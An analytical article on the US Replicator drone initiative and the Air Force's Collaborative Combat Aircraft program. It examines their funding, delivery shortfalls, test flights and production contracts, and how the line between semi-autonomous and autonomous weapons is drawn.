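# Replicator and Collaborative Combat Aircraft as tests of scaled military autonomy

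## The two programs and the claim they are used to test

Replicator and the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are United States military programs of the 2020s for putting uncrewed, partly autonomous machines into service in large numbers. Replicator was a push by the Pentagon's civilian leadership to get thousands of small drones and robot boats to the forces within two years. The CCA program is the Air Force's longer effort to buy a new class of uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters. Both bear on whether machines that now carry out single attacks will eventually take over running campaigns.

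On August 28, 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced Replicator at a defense-industry conference. She promised that the department would field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems in several domains, including air, land and sea, within 18 to 24 months. In a second speech nine days later, according to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023), she proposed to counter China's advantage in mass, meaning more ships, missiles and forces, with machines that were "small, smart, cheap, and many". The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a further aim of making an opponent spend an expensive interceptor missile on each cheap drone.

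Hicks created no new acquisition program and asked for no new money in the first year. The armed services bought the machines through their own offices, and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, coordinated them. In their history *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026), her speechwriter, recall that Hicks announced the number and the deadline before anyone had chosen the machines. The services then nominated products that companies could already make or nearly make, such as AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). In September 2024, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin opened a second round, Replicator 2, to counter small enemy drones, and the original effort became Replicator 1. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), took over Replicator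 1 in 2025.

The CCA program has developed more slowly. The Air Force and two government research bodies spent about a decade testing autonomy software and modular aircraft. In 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, an Air Force official described a notional plan for 1,000 jets. As with Replicator, the aim was greater numbers. The Air Force's fleet has shrunk since the 1990s, partly because aircraft cost so much, and Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, put the price of a CCA at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2024), the service hired five companies to design the jets in January 2024 and in April chose two of them, Anduril and General Atomics, to build test aircraft. Both won production contracts in June 2026. In *Air Force advances future of air superiority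 with CCA contracts*, the U.S. Air Force then said it planned to have over 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually.

Replicator tried to speed up purchases of systems that mostly already existed, while the CCA program had to develop a new aircraft and the software to fly it in combat. If Replicator fell short, the most likely causes would be contracts, factories and budgets. The CCA program could also fall short because of problems with the aircraft itself, or because pilots did not trust it.

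### Four terms

An *attritable* system is one cheap enough that commanders accept losing it in use. Soon after the launch, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University stressed that attritable does not mean expendable. Hicks had spoken of using the machines for three to five years, so they would need the fuel and navigation to return. A small scouting drone that returns from nine flights and is lost on the tenth fits that definition. In practice the Pentagon used the word more broadly, since it also chose the Switchblade for Replicator, which destroys itself when it hits. The definition also mattered somewhat for budgets. Hicks and Sherman recall that at the first steering meeting, one service's leader wanted a definition that would not conflict with that service's other modernization plans.

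To *field* a system is to deliver it to a military unit that can use it. The definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) excludes testing, exercises and experiments. Selecting, contracting for and building a machine are earlier steps. Hicks approved the first batch of Replicator systems in December 2023, but the first units received theirs only in the spring of 2024. According to a former DIU official, in mid-2025 hundreds of systems had been delivered and thousands more were on contract. Air Force Materiel Command reported that an Anduril CCA fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target in July 2026, but the aircraft was still a test article.

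*Mission autonomy* is the software that decides how an aircraft carries out an assigned task, as distinct from the flight software that keeps it flying. If a fighter pilot tells a CCA to search a block of sky to the north, the flight software holds height and speed, while the mission autonomy works out the search pattern, where to point the sensors and how to stay clear of a known missile battery. The Air Force buys the two separately, and a government-owned software standard lets it run one company's code on another company's jet. By February 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*, General Atomics had flown its aircraft with software from Collins Aerospace. A software update alone could therefore make a CCA already in service much more autonomous, or much less.

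The last term is the *level* of war. The tactical level is the single engagement, the operational level is the campaign that links engagements together, and the strategic level is the choice of war aims and of how far to escalate. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025, in which quadcopter drones attacked airfields deep inside Russia, involved decisions at all three levels. Choosing which parked aircraft a drone should dive on was tactical, choosing the airfields, the day and the number of drones was operational, and deciding whether to strike that far into Russia, given how Moscow might retaliate, was strategic. The drones' software played a part only in the tactical decisions. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and the software could correct a drone's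 path after the radio link failed, rank the targets and set off the charge.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

United States policy distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the targets. Under the Pentagon's 2023 Directive 3000.09, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank or a general class of target does not. A missile that steers itself onto the tank its operator picked is therefore semi-autonomous, no matter how advanced its steering is.

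Anduril's Altius 600, one of the drones chosen for Replicator 1, is semi-autonomous. It can recognize and track targets on its own, and Anduril has marketed it as able to fly the whole mission with an operator only supervising. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview, cited by Just Security, that the operator makes the final call to engage or abort. By contrast, the Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects and attacks any enemy radar that switches on, so the weapon itself selects the target. Just Security judges that the Harpy was arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, which would mean that weapons that choose their own targets have existed for more than thirty years.

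Policy classes a weapon that can select and engage targets as autonomous even if a person is watching and can shut it off. Such a weapon needs the approval of senior officials unless it falls under one of a few exemptions, most of them defensive. Intended use can change the category, so the Altius might be reclassified if its owners altered a setting and an order. The boundary can also be unclear in combat. Just Security describes a hypothetical swarm sent against a particular tank formation that has scattered by the time the drones arrive, which raises the question of whether they may then hunt the tanks one by one. A White House memorandum of 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, so the wording may change. For now the Air Force describes the CCA as semi-autonomous, and it emphasized after the July test that humans keep oversight of weapon release.

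### Upward creep and its three scales

Upward creep is the forecast that autonomy will spread from tactical tasks to operational decisions and then to strategic ones. Testing it requires a rule for when a decision has passed from a person to software, and a workable one follows from the logic of the weapons directive. A commander who chooses among plans drafted by software is still making the decision, but if the software's orders go out unless an officer stops them, the software is making it. Cases where an officer approves proposals faster than anyone could read them fall somewhere in between and would be hard to classify.

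Some companies already advertise tools for the higher levels. Scale AI uses the phrase "agentic warfare" for systems that would plan and carry out multi-step actions and offer commanders courses of action at every echelon. This is a vendor's sales description, so it is weak evidence of what any headquarters has delegated to software. The directive covers weapon systems, and Just Security finds it unclear where planning software of this kind would fall.

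Programs such as Replicator bear on military autonomy because large numbers of machines seem to require it. CSET gave two reasons in 2023. Software lets one operator control many vehicles, and a machine that needs no radio link keeps working when jammed. A further conjecture is that, with enough machines in the air, only software may be quick enough to assign them to targets. This conjecture conflates three things that can increase separately: how many machines are fielded, how much each one decides for itself, and the level of war at which the software makes decisions.

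| Force | Machines fielded | What each decides for itself | Highest level at which software decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, each steered by hand over a video link | 10,000 | Almost nothing | None |
| An aircraft that searches an area and picks its own targets | 1 | Which target to attack, and when | Tactical |
| Crewed jets whose targets for a two-week campaign come from planning software, unless staff object | 0 uncrewed | Not applicable | Operational |

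The first force could double its drones without moving on the other two scales. It could also install new software overnight and rise sharply on the second scale without buying anything. Ten thousand drones is a realistic figure, since CSET estimated that Ukraine lost up to that many a month in 2023. The force in the last row has no drones but has gone furthest up, which is a problem for anyone who measures autonomy by counting drones.

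The scales affect one another. Jamming and a shortage of operators push a large force toward more autonomous machines, but onboard autonomy also makes each vehicle more complex and expensive, so a program that needs large numbers quickly may end up with less autonomous ones. CSET expected most of Replicator's autonomy to be simple, because training AI for combat is costly and the program aimed to field many cheap systems fast. By its estimates, $600 million would buy 10,000 basic commercial-grade drones, and $500 million would buy 2,000 better military ones.

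### What a fair test would look for

The numerical test is how many machines units have received and can use by a given date, excluding those only contracted for or announced. CSET read "multiple thousands" as at least 2,000, which sets the minimum for Replicator by August 2025. For CCA, the measure is the number of aircraft in operational squadrons, compared with the plan for over 150 by the end of the decade. Since commanders expect to lose attritable machines, a careful count would also separate total deliveries from what remains in stock.

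A useful measure for the second scale is what a machine does after its operator's last instruction. Testers can cut the radio link and see whether it goes home, continues to the target already chosen, or finds another. Hicks said at the launch that the systems should keep working even with communications degraded or denied, according to The War Zone's *Replicator Is DoD's Big Play To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The number of machines one operator can supervise is another fair measure. The test has to record what a machine can do separately from what it is permitted to do, or one study will classify the Altius as autonomous and the next as semi-autonomous.

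Evidence on the third scale would come from headquarters and would show who set the order of targets across a campaign, who moved forces between sectors, and how often staff overruled the software's proposals. Neither program was mainly meant to automate that work. A CCA's mission autonomy begins with a task someone else has assigned. The closest either program comes is the software in Replicator 1's second batch, which Hicks and Sherman describe as covering communications, command and control, and cooperation among a mixed fleet. An official quoted by the Congressional Research Service spoke of it creating "lethal effects" and responding to a changing environment, which sounds like tactical coordination within a mission.

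Much of the Replicator record is classified, which makes some parts of the claim harder to test than others. Hicks and Sherman write that they decided early never to make some details public, because they expected Chinese spies to go after them. By agreement, even the sum Congress acknowledged for fiscal year 2024, "more than $200,000,000", was smaller than the true one. By November 2024 the Pentagon had named only a fraction of the companies taking part, and some members of Congress complained that they too could learn little. Rough numbers still tend to come out through budgets and former officials, but it is harder to learn what the machines do in exercises. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Indo-Pacific, said in December 2025 that his forces were exercising with Replicator live, "in secure spaces". The lack of public information about autonomy in those exercises is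 therefore weak evidence that there was little of it. The founders cannot fill this gap, because they left office in January 2025, have a stake in the program's reputation, and write that they cannot say whether it met its goal on time.

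## Replicator: what was promised and what was delivered

Outsiders could, in principle, check whether the department met Hicks's goal of multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025. In an interview with the venture-capital firm a16z, she said the first measure of success was whether the department had met the goal on time, in the thousands and across several domains. She also had the wider aim of giving the department a buying process it could reuse, and officials emphasized that aim more after the deadline had passed.

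### How the goal took shape

Hicks and Sherman trace the idea to June 2023, when Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders concentrate on delivering one capability quickly. They hoped that a visible success would loosen the rest of the purchasing system. Hicks chose uncrewed systems, which she thought every service had neglected, and a small group then checked whether the services' budgets already contained enough nearly finished machines. That check produced the phrase "multiple thousands in multiple domains". The number was thus an estimate of what existing budget lines might yield in two years, made before any service had nominated a machine. Hicks and Sherman do not show how it was calculated.

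The Pentagon's senior leaders agreed to a charter for a steering group that would work on one problem at a time, but Hicks's team deliberately left out both the name Replicator and the choice of drones. Hicks had watched other leaders' ideas shrink as officials negotiated over them, and she reckoned that a promise she had already made in public would be hard to weaken. Because of this secrecy, for months she would not or could not say which machines Replicator would include, what they would cost or whose money would pay for them. Some potential suppliers called the effort "very disorganized and confusing", a complaint that the Congressional Research Service still listed in 2026.

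Hicks and Sherman return to the precedent of the MRAP, the blast-resistant truck that Secretary of Defense Robert Gates rushed to American troops in the 2000s. Government auditors attributed its success to proven technology, few requirements, and testing that overlapped with production. The Marine Corps program manager added a cause that is harder to repeat, "an almost unlimited budget". Replicator also relied on nearly finished products and pressure from senior leaders, but it had no wartime budget.

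In July 2023 the Senate Appropriations Committee objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start programs outside the yearly budget cycle, so Hicks's team designed Replicator to run on money that Congress had already approved or would consider in the ordinary way. The Congressional Research Service quotes testimony that William Greenwalt, a military analyst, gave 22 months before Replicator's deadline. He said the Pentagon's acquisition system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" except in very limited circumstances, and then only outside the normal budgeting rules.

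### Choosing the machines

The steering group first met in late September 2023. Pentagon offices normally take one to two years to confirm that commanders need a capability and to choose a system that provides it, largely because each office waits for the previous one to finish. Replicator's staff put the offices on a secure call together and ran most of the other steps at the same time. By late December Hicks had approved the first tranche, or batch of selected systems, and sent some nominations back for more work.

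The robot boats took longer to start. In November 2023, the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) told companies to expect a first request for proposals in December. The request for boats opened on January 30, 2024, and drew over a hundred applications. That May, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024), the Pentagon still expected to award the contracts in the summer, which would leave new boat builders about a year to meet the deadline.

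The public learned of the first tranche on May 6, 2024, more than four months after Hicks approved it. Hicks and Sherman attribute part of the delay to an administrative oversight. The team needed a guide that set out which facts were secret, but discovered that DIU, which normally handles unclassified commercial technology, had never had the authority to classify anything. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office had to issue the guide. The team also reviewed suppliers' computer security before naming them. The first machines reached a unit within weeks of the announcement, so the delay in announcing the tranche is weak evidence of how fast production was moving.

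Hicks approved a second tranche in the summer of 2024, and the Pentagon announced it in November. Except for software, whoever nominated a system now had to fund it, a requirement meant to make the services treat the machines as their own. DIU paid for the first round of solicitations in most cases. By the time of the announcement, according to the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2024), the department had considered more than 500 firms and given contracts to over 30, three quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry.

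The Pentagon has confirmed only some of the systems in the table. The Congressional Research Service describes the others as reported selections.

| System | Maker | What it is | Public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition, bought for the Army | Confirmed, May 2024 |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition, for Marine Corps trials of long-range strike by small units | Confirmed, November 2024 |
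| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small scouting drone for Army companies | Confirmed, November 2024 |
| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small scouting drone for Army companies, with interchangeable payloads | Confirmed, November 2024 |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Four competing firms | Air Force prototype for cheaper long-range strike | Confirmed, November 2024 |
| Uncrewed surface vessels | Not announced in May 2024 | Robot boats for the Navy | Type confirmed, May 2024 |
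| Dive-LD | Anduril | Uncrewed undersea vehicle | Reported |
| DroneHunter F700 | Fortem Technologies | Drone that intercepts other drones | Reported |

The table lists no ground or space systems, although Hicks had suggested both, including robot vehicles to carry supplies and satellites to keep communications open. Replicator's claim to cover several domains therefore rests on air and sea systems, and the sea systems are hard to assess because the Pentagon classified some of them in both tranches. A raw total would also count a single-use Switchblade the same as a reusable Ghost-X, or a robot boat that may cost far more than either.

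The Enterprise Test Vehicle was probably never going to count toward the goal. In November 2024 the Air Force and DIU planned to spend the next year developing and demonstrating designs from several companies, which would have taken them past August 2025. Yet the same announcement included a promise to field the selected capabilities by that date. Either the promise covered only some of them, or the department was counting on a design going from prototype to mass production in nine months.

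### The money

Hicks's team expected Replicator to cost about $500 million in each of its first two years, and she made the $1 billion total public in March 2024. In November 2023 she had given a much vaguer public estimate of about 0.5 percent of the defense budget, which would have been more than $4 billion.

The plan for the first year assumed that Congress would pass the 2024 defense budget reasonably soon, at roughly the levels its committees had already approved. Congress passed it in March 2024, six months late. In the meantime, the Pentagon asked for permission to reprogram $300 million, which means moving money Congress had approved for one purpose to another. It proposed taking the money from accounts where spending was slow and there was some to spare. Representative Mike Gallagher had warned against taking money from the budget for long-range anti-ship missiles, and Hicks assured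 him that she would not. Such a request normally goes through four committees. This time, Hicks and Sherman write, Senate appropriators took the accounts the Pentagon had offered, cancelled the old funding and put the money into the 2024 defense bill.

The published figures are easy to misread because the amount in the 2024 appropriations act was deliberately lower than the real one. The Congressional Research Service adds a $300 million reprogramming request to $200 million of 2024 appropriations. In its May 2024 announcement, the Department of Defense instead counted about $300 million from the act, in support of the reprogramming request, and said the rest came from existing authorities and defense-wide accounts. The two breakdowns therefore probably describe the same money, at least in part. Both put first-year funding at about $500 million.

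DIU also had a flexible budget of its own, which rose to $983 million in 2024. Aditi Kumar, DIU's principal deputy director until early 2025, said at the event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that some of this money went to autonomous systems, both under the Replicator label and outside it. The official $1 billion therefore did not cover all the department's spending on them.

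The second year went worse. The Pentagon asked for another $500 million for fiscal year 2025, which began in October 2024, but instead of passing a regular defense budget, Congress kept the department on a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that largely freezes spending at the previous year's amounts and purposes. In April 2025 Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million, which matches the first year's money alone. A separate spending law, signed on July 4, 2025, eight weeks before the deadline, contained $500 million for attritable autonomous systems, and Hicks and Sherman read this as filling the gap. They estimate that other parts of the law put $4 billion to $8 billion into expanding the kinds of systems Replicator had bought, although they doubt that anyone in government will confirm a figure.

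### How many machines reached the forces

Until the deadline, officials spoke of progress but gave no totals. In August 2024 Hicks said that the department was "on track" to reach multiple thousands by the end of August 2025, according to Air University's *Defense Community Increasing Pace of Innovation, Hicks Says*. She repeated the claim in January 2025, in her last major speech. In June 2025 Pete Hegseth, the next administration's Secretary of Defense, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in writing that Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands" of systems, with thousands more planned in the next budget. His endorsement is useful because his administration had scrapped many of its predecessor's projects, but "toward" leaves open how many systems any unit had received.

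The first public number came on August 21, 2025, when T.S. Allen, an Army officer who had run Replicator 1 at DIU until June, said at a Brookings Institution panel that hundreds of machines had been delivered, with thousands more on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". He was counting machines in the hands of regular units, not ones sent to "some exercise in Indiana", and he considered the result a win. His figure is for June, though, and he did not say how many more the factories would finish by the end of August.

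A week later, on the second anniversary of Hicks's speech, Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, gave reporters much the same answer. "We were able to field hundreds, not multiple 1,000s," she said, according to Aviation Today. This is the closest thing to an admission in the record, but its scope is uncertain because the article presents her number as a count of Switchblades alone. If she meant only Switchblades, scouting drones and any secret systems would add to the total, which could have passed a thousand. If she meant all systems, her number agrees with Allen's.

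Most later references to "hundreds" lead back to these two people, so repetition has made the figure look better supported than it is. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to one former defense official and links to the Brookings panel. The Washington Times (2025) based its November article on a dozen interviews but took its number from the Congressional Research Service. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* mentions several current and former officials but names only Allen and Pearson.

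The figure of "hundreds" is still probably right, at least for the summer of 2025. Allen and Pearson both wanted to present Replicator as a success, so they had little reason to choose a low number. The main doubt is that, given the secrecy, the Pentagon might have understated deliveries as it had understated the budget. Taken literally, "hundreds" means 200 to 999 machines, so Replicator had delivered between a tenth and half of 2,000, CSET's minimum reading of what Hicks promised. Some executives with Replicator contracts told The Washington Times that they never learned the exact target, so the true fraction might be lower.

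What happened after August 2025 is less clear. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it was ensuring "the successful transition of proven Replicator capabilities" to the services, but declined to discuss numbers. In December Admiral Paparo, whose Pacific command was the main customer, said the effort was "very much alive" and had made "even greater strides" in recent months. His view carries some weight because his forces would have to use the machines in combat, but he gave no count either. Hicks and Sherman were unsure whether the deadline had been met, but wrote in June 2026 that the goal "may have indeed been met" since. That is quite possible, given that thousands of machines were on contract in mid-2025. If so, Replicator reached its number late and still failed the test Hicks set.

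A review by the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, might have settled more of this. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2024), issued that July, gave the objective as judging how well the services and DIU had picked systems to meet the Pacific command's needs. Congressional researchers still described the review as ongoing in January 2026, but it had finished four months earlier. The public page for the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (2025) is dated September 2, 2025, and has a notice that the report contains classified information and has no redacted version. The report's title covers only the first tranche. Since the inspectors set out to examine how officials chose the systems, the report may not contain a delivery count.

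Even a full count of deliveries would leave out much of what a commander would want to know. Allen described an Army brigade that had no modern drones when its commander took over, before Replicator supplied it with Switchblades, Ghost-X drones and C-100s. The commander reported that they were among his most lethal systems in exercises. His staff then spent about an hour listing the faults that still needed fixing. A delivery record would count every machine the brigade received, but it would not show the faults, the losses in training, or how much any of the machines did without an operator.

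### Why the deliveries fell short

The schedule explains much of the shortfall. Hicks's team spent four of the 24 months choosing the first tranche, and three more passed before Congress approved the 2024 budget. That left 17 months to sign most of the contracts, expand production and deliver. Systems in the second tranche had about a year, and the second year's funding arrived eight weeks before the deadline. A program on that schedule would probably reach its deadline with many machines on order and few delivered, which is what Allen described. Industry sources told The Washington Times that the acquisition process made it difficult, if not impossible, to get from contract to fielding in the time Hicks had allowed. Greenwalt had made essentially the same point to Congress in 2023.

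Late funding made Replicator's schedule harder to meet. Kumar put the price of an American drone of the relevant kind at roughly $150,000 to $200,000. At that price, the first $500 million, half the budget, would have bought between 2,500 and 3,300 drones if spent on nothing else, which might just have reached the bottom of the promised range. But that money also had to pay for robot boats, counter-drone systems and software. Hicks and Sherman fairly complain that the regular budget process "completely broke down" while Replicator was under way, but they also point out that the department had spent nearly five years in total under continuing resolutions since 2011. A late budget was therefore likely in 2023, and a plan that depended on on-time funding was fragile from the start.

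The evidence on factories is mixed. Kumar recalled that AeroVironment was making Switchblade 600s "in the single digits" before Replicator, so deliveries in the hundreds were a large increase. Pearson told Aviation Today that vendors were able to raise output once the Pentagon gave them a clear order. But high winds and wildfires in Southern California disrupted AeroVironment's manufacturing and supplies in the winter before the deadline, the company told investors in March 2025. The Army had planned to field more than 1,000 Switchblades under Replicator within about a year, so a stoppage at AeroVironment could have noticeably reduced the total. Hicks and Sherman mention the fires but note that the company was only one of several suppliers. A general shortage of parts seems a weaker explanation. Kumar thought Replicator's quantities were too small to test the supply chain properly, and that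 problems with batteries and other components would show up at hundreds of thousands of machines.

Some of the delay came from a deliberate choice. Kumar said DIU mixed products that were ready to scale with bets on new firms that "may not get to hundreds or thousands" in time, because it also wanted more companies in the business. Sources told The Washington Times that some of the favored newcomers had only prototypes. Allen conceded that the team "probably didn't select the perfect systems". He expected the initiative to have its largest effect on the Navy, which he thought would have perhaps the world's largest fleet of uncrewed surface vessels by the late 2020s. If he is right, some of Replicator's best investments could not have helped it meet its deadline. DIU could have raised the count by buying more small scouting drones, but they would have been less useful over the long distances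 of the Pacific.

The change of administration is the hardest cause to judge. One former defense official told The Washington Times that the Trump administration treated Replicator as "an extremely low priority" when it took over, because it was a Biden project. Another said that service purchases fell during the transition and that DIU had to buy drones itself to make up the difference. Hicks and Sherman left office believing the program was on schedule, which is consistent with a loss of momentum afterwards. But all these witnesses worked for the Pentagon before or during the handover and have an interest in blaming the transition. Hegseth's testimony is evidence against this explanation, and Allen, who served under both administrations, mentioned no loss of support at the panel. DIU's director, Doug Beck, resigned only in August 2025, and Replicator 1 moved to DAWG, under Special Operations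 Command, around the deadline, too late to have caused the shortfall.

Technical problems also played some part, though the public record does not allow a firm estimate of how much they reduced deliveries. Hicks and Sherman recount that the Wall Street Journal gave "delays" as one reason for the move to DAWG. Both the boats and their software had failures in trials. Kumar recalled that in August 2023 everyone, including her, thought first about hardware, but she came to think that software was the harder problem. Allen added that it took about six months to gather the department's scattered test data for developers before much of the autonomy work could begin. The Pentagon later hired seven companies to supply the software. Those problems limited what the machines could do together, but they are a less convincing reason why the count stopped at hundreds, because a Switchblade can reach a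 brigade and be useful to it without any swarm software.

The evidence suggests that late orders were the main cause of the shortfall, followed by the missing second-year money. Neither has much to do with whether the machines worked. Had Congress passed both budgets on time, Replicator might have delivered one or two thousand systems by August 2025, though probably still in fewer domains than Hicks intended.

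### Replicator 2

The second round of Replicator began while purchases for the first were still under way. Hicks and her co-chair, Admiral Christopher Grady, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had chosen the focus of the first round almost alone. This time they consulted the services and commands and gave Austin several options. He picked defense against small drones. Unidentified drones had been flying over bases in the United States, and Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones at ships in the Red Sea. Austin had commanded troops in Iraq when cheap roadside bombs were killing Americans, and he saw small drones as a similar threat. His memorandum of September 27, 2024, gave priority to "our most critical installations and force concentrations".

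In late August 2025 Hegseth created Joint Interagency Task Force 401 to lead the Pentagon's work against small drones, and told officials to fold Replicator 2's resources into it. On January 11, 2026, the task force announced the first Replicator 2 purchase, for use against drones inside the United States. The system purchased was probably the DroneHunter F700, since the Congressional Research Service cites the announcement as its source for that system. The announcement came more than fifteen months after Replicator 2 began, whereas Replicator 1 had delivered its first machines to soldiers about nine months after Hicks's speech.

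## Collaborative Combat Aircraft: schedule, orders and flights

The CCA program also began with a number, but at first it had no deadline. On March 7, 2023, almost six months before Hicks announced Replicator, Kendall told a conference that he had given Air Force planners a nominal fleet size. "That planning assumption is 1,000 CCAs," he said, as Rosenberg reported in *Aiming high*. He had assumed two CCAs for each of 500 advanced fighters, of which 300 were F-35s and 200 were a new jet that the service later named the F-47.

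Kendall told reporters afterwards, according to Janes, that the number was "somewhat arbitrary" and that he did not know how many CCAs the Air Force would end up with. Planners needed a figure to work out how to organize the units, how much range space they would need for training, and how to maintain the aircraft. Kendall's number came from counting the fighters that might use wingmen, whereas Hicks's came from existing budgets. His method gives some idea of how many CCAs would be useful but not of how fast anyone could build them. In April 2024 he told Congress that the Air Force might eventually buy 1,000 to 2,000.

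Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, in an article on the 2025 budget, that Kendall expected the first CCAs to be ready for combat in 2028.

### From selection to first flight

In April 2024, the Air Force picked Anduril and General Atomics over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman, three of the largest American makers of military aircraft. Both winners already had a design. Anduril had acquired a large uncrewed aircraft called Fury when it bought Blue Force Technologies, a small North Carolina company, in September 2023. General Atomics based its bid on the XQ-67A, an experimental jet that it had built for the Air Force's research laboratory and first flown two months before the selection.

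The General Atomics prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft Missions Come into Focus* (Tirpak, 2025) puts the time from contract to first flight at 16 months, while the company claims 15. Anduril expected to fly its YFQ-44A in September, then in early October, but it did not fly until October 31, 556 days after development began, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *US Air Force* (2026). The Y in both names marks a prototype, and the Air Force dropped it for the production versions, the FQ-42A Vengeance and the FQ-44A Fury.

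Troy Meink, who became Secretary of the Air Force in 2025, said that the jets had gone from contract to first flight in under 18 months, "almost unheard of in aircraft development". By the 556-day count, Anduril missed that mark by about a week. More importantly, the count started after both companies had done part of the design work. Still, the pace is unusual. The Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) put the average time for a major American weapon program to deliver a capability at more than 12 years, but a first flight comes long before delivery, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If the first CCAs are ready for combat in 2028, the program will have taken about four years from the selection, or five from Kendall's speech.

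### Weapons tests and a crash

When Anduril's jet first flew, the Air Force described a plan for three testing efforts to run at the same time. The companies run their own development tests, a government team at Edwards Air Force Base in California evaluates the aircraft independently, and the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how crews would use them. As a result, airmen were handling prototypes before the engineers had finished testing them.

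Weapons testing began in February 2026 and went in steps, according to 45eNord.ca's *Le « drone de chasse » YFQ-44A Fury a tiré son premier missile AIM-120* (2026), which relied on the Air Force's account. The YFQ-44A started by flying with an inert missile under its wing so engineers could check how the extra load affected its handling. They then tested the data link between aircraft and missile in simulation to make sure the jet carried out an operator's commands accurately. They fired a missile only after these tests.

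On April 6, during this work, a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after takeoff in California. Nobody was hurt, but General Atomics lost the aircraft and stopped flying the type. Ryan's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program* reports that the company traced the accident to its autopilot, which had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. In *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president told Aviation Week that the autopilot was a new design for this prototype. The fault was therefore in the flight software, so the crash doesn't show whether the mission autonomy works. The company changed the software and resumed flights after about a month.

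The crash had little effect on the schedule, probably because the Air Force was paying for two designs. Airmen from the experimental unit flew several sorties with Anduril's jet at Edwards that month, and ground testing of the General Atomics aircraft continued. Ten weeks after the crash, the Air Force gave General Atomics a production contract.

On July 15 the Air Force announced that a YFQ-44A had fired an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile. Stassis (2026) reported in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Military Times) that the missile was inert and the target was digital. The shot was good evidence that the aircraft could release a missile cleanly and exchange data with it, but not that it could find and destroy an enemy aircraft that was maneuvering and jamming.

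A week later, on July 21 and 22, the experimental unit took both types to Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. De Vries (2026), in *Air Force Fighter Drones Fly Their First Exercise Outside the Test Range*, calls it the first time the aircraft had operated outside a formal test environment. Airmen loaded weapons, and the unit studied how well crews could service the jets and launch them again, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft at Creech*. This work may matter as much as a missile shot, because the Air Force wants to scatter CCAs across small bases in the Pacific, where a jet that needs its manufacturer's engineers to prepare it for another flight would be of little use.

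The flights became more demanding in the autumn. By September 21, the General Atomics jet was flying with crewed fighters, but trials of the two as a team had not begun (Trevithick, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*, 2026). In October an F-22 pilot gave tactical orders in flight to a single YFQ-44A. In November the YFQ-42A fired its own AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay, again at a digital target. Anduril's aircraft carries its missiles under the wings, where they add drag and make the jet easier to see on radar. The Air Force had said in July that the General Atomics shot would come in the fall, and it kept to that schedule despite the crash. Both types were next due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, according to Indian Defense News' *Collaborative Combat Aircraft History* (2026).

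### The production contracts of June 2026

The Air Force announced production contracts for both aircraft on June 17, 2026, and said it had awarded them four months ahead of schedule. The claim is roughly right but slightly overstated. Since April 2024 the service had promised a production decision in fiscal year 2026, without giving a more exact date, and the contracts came about three and a half months before that year ended on September 30. In March, Dale White, the general in charge of the program, still expected the decision in the summer or fall.

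The Air Force declined to disclose the value of the contracts or how many aircraft each company would build, according to Military Times. It does not plan to choose a main supplier of mission autonomy until summer 2027.

The fiscal 2027 budget was the first in which the Air Force asked Congress for funds to buy CCAs rather than develop them. It requested $996.5 million, plus $150 million to prepare for the following year's purchases, but did not give a quantity. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027* estimated that the $996.5 million would buy around 40 aircraft if the price fell below $25 million each, though spare parts would take up some of the money. By comparison, the Air Force requested 38 F-35s, its main fighter, in the same budget.

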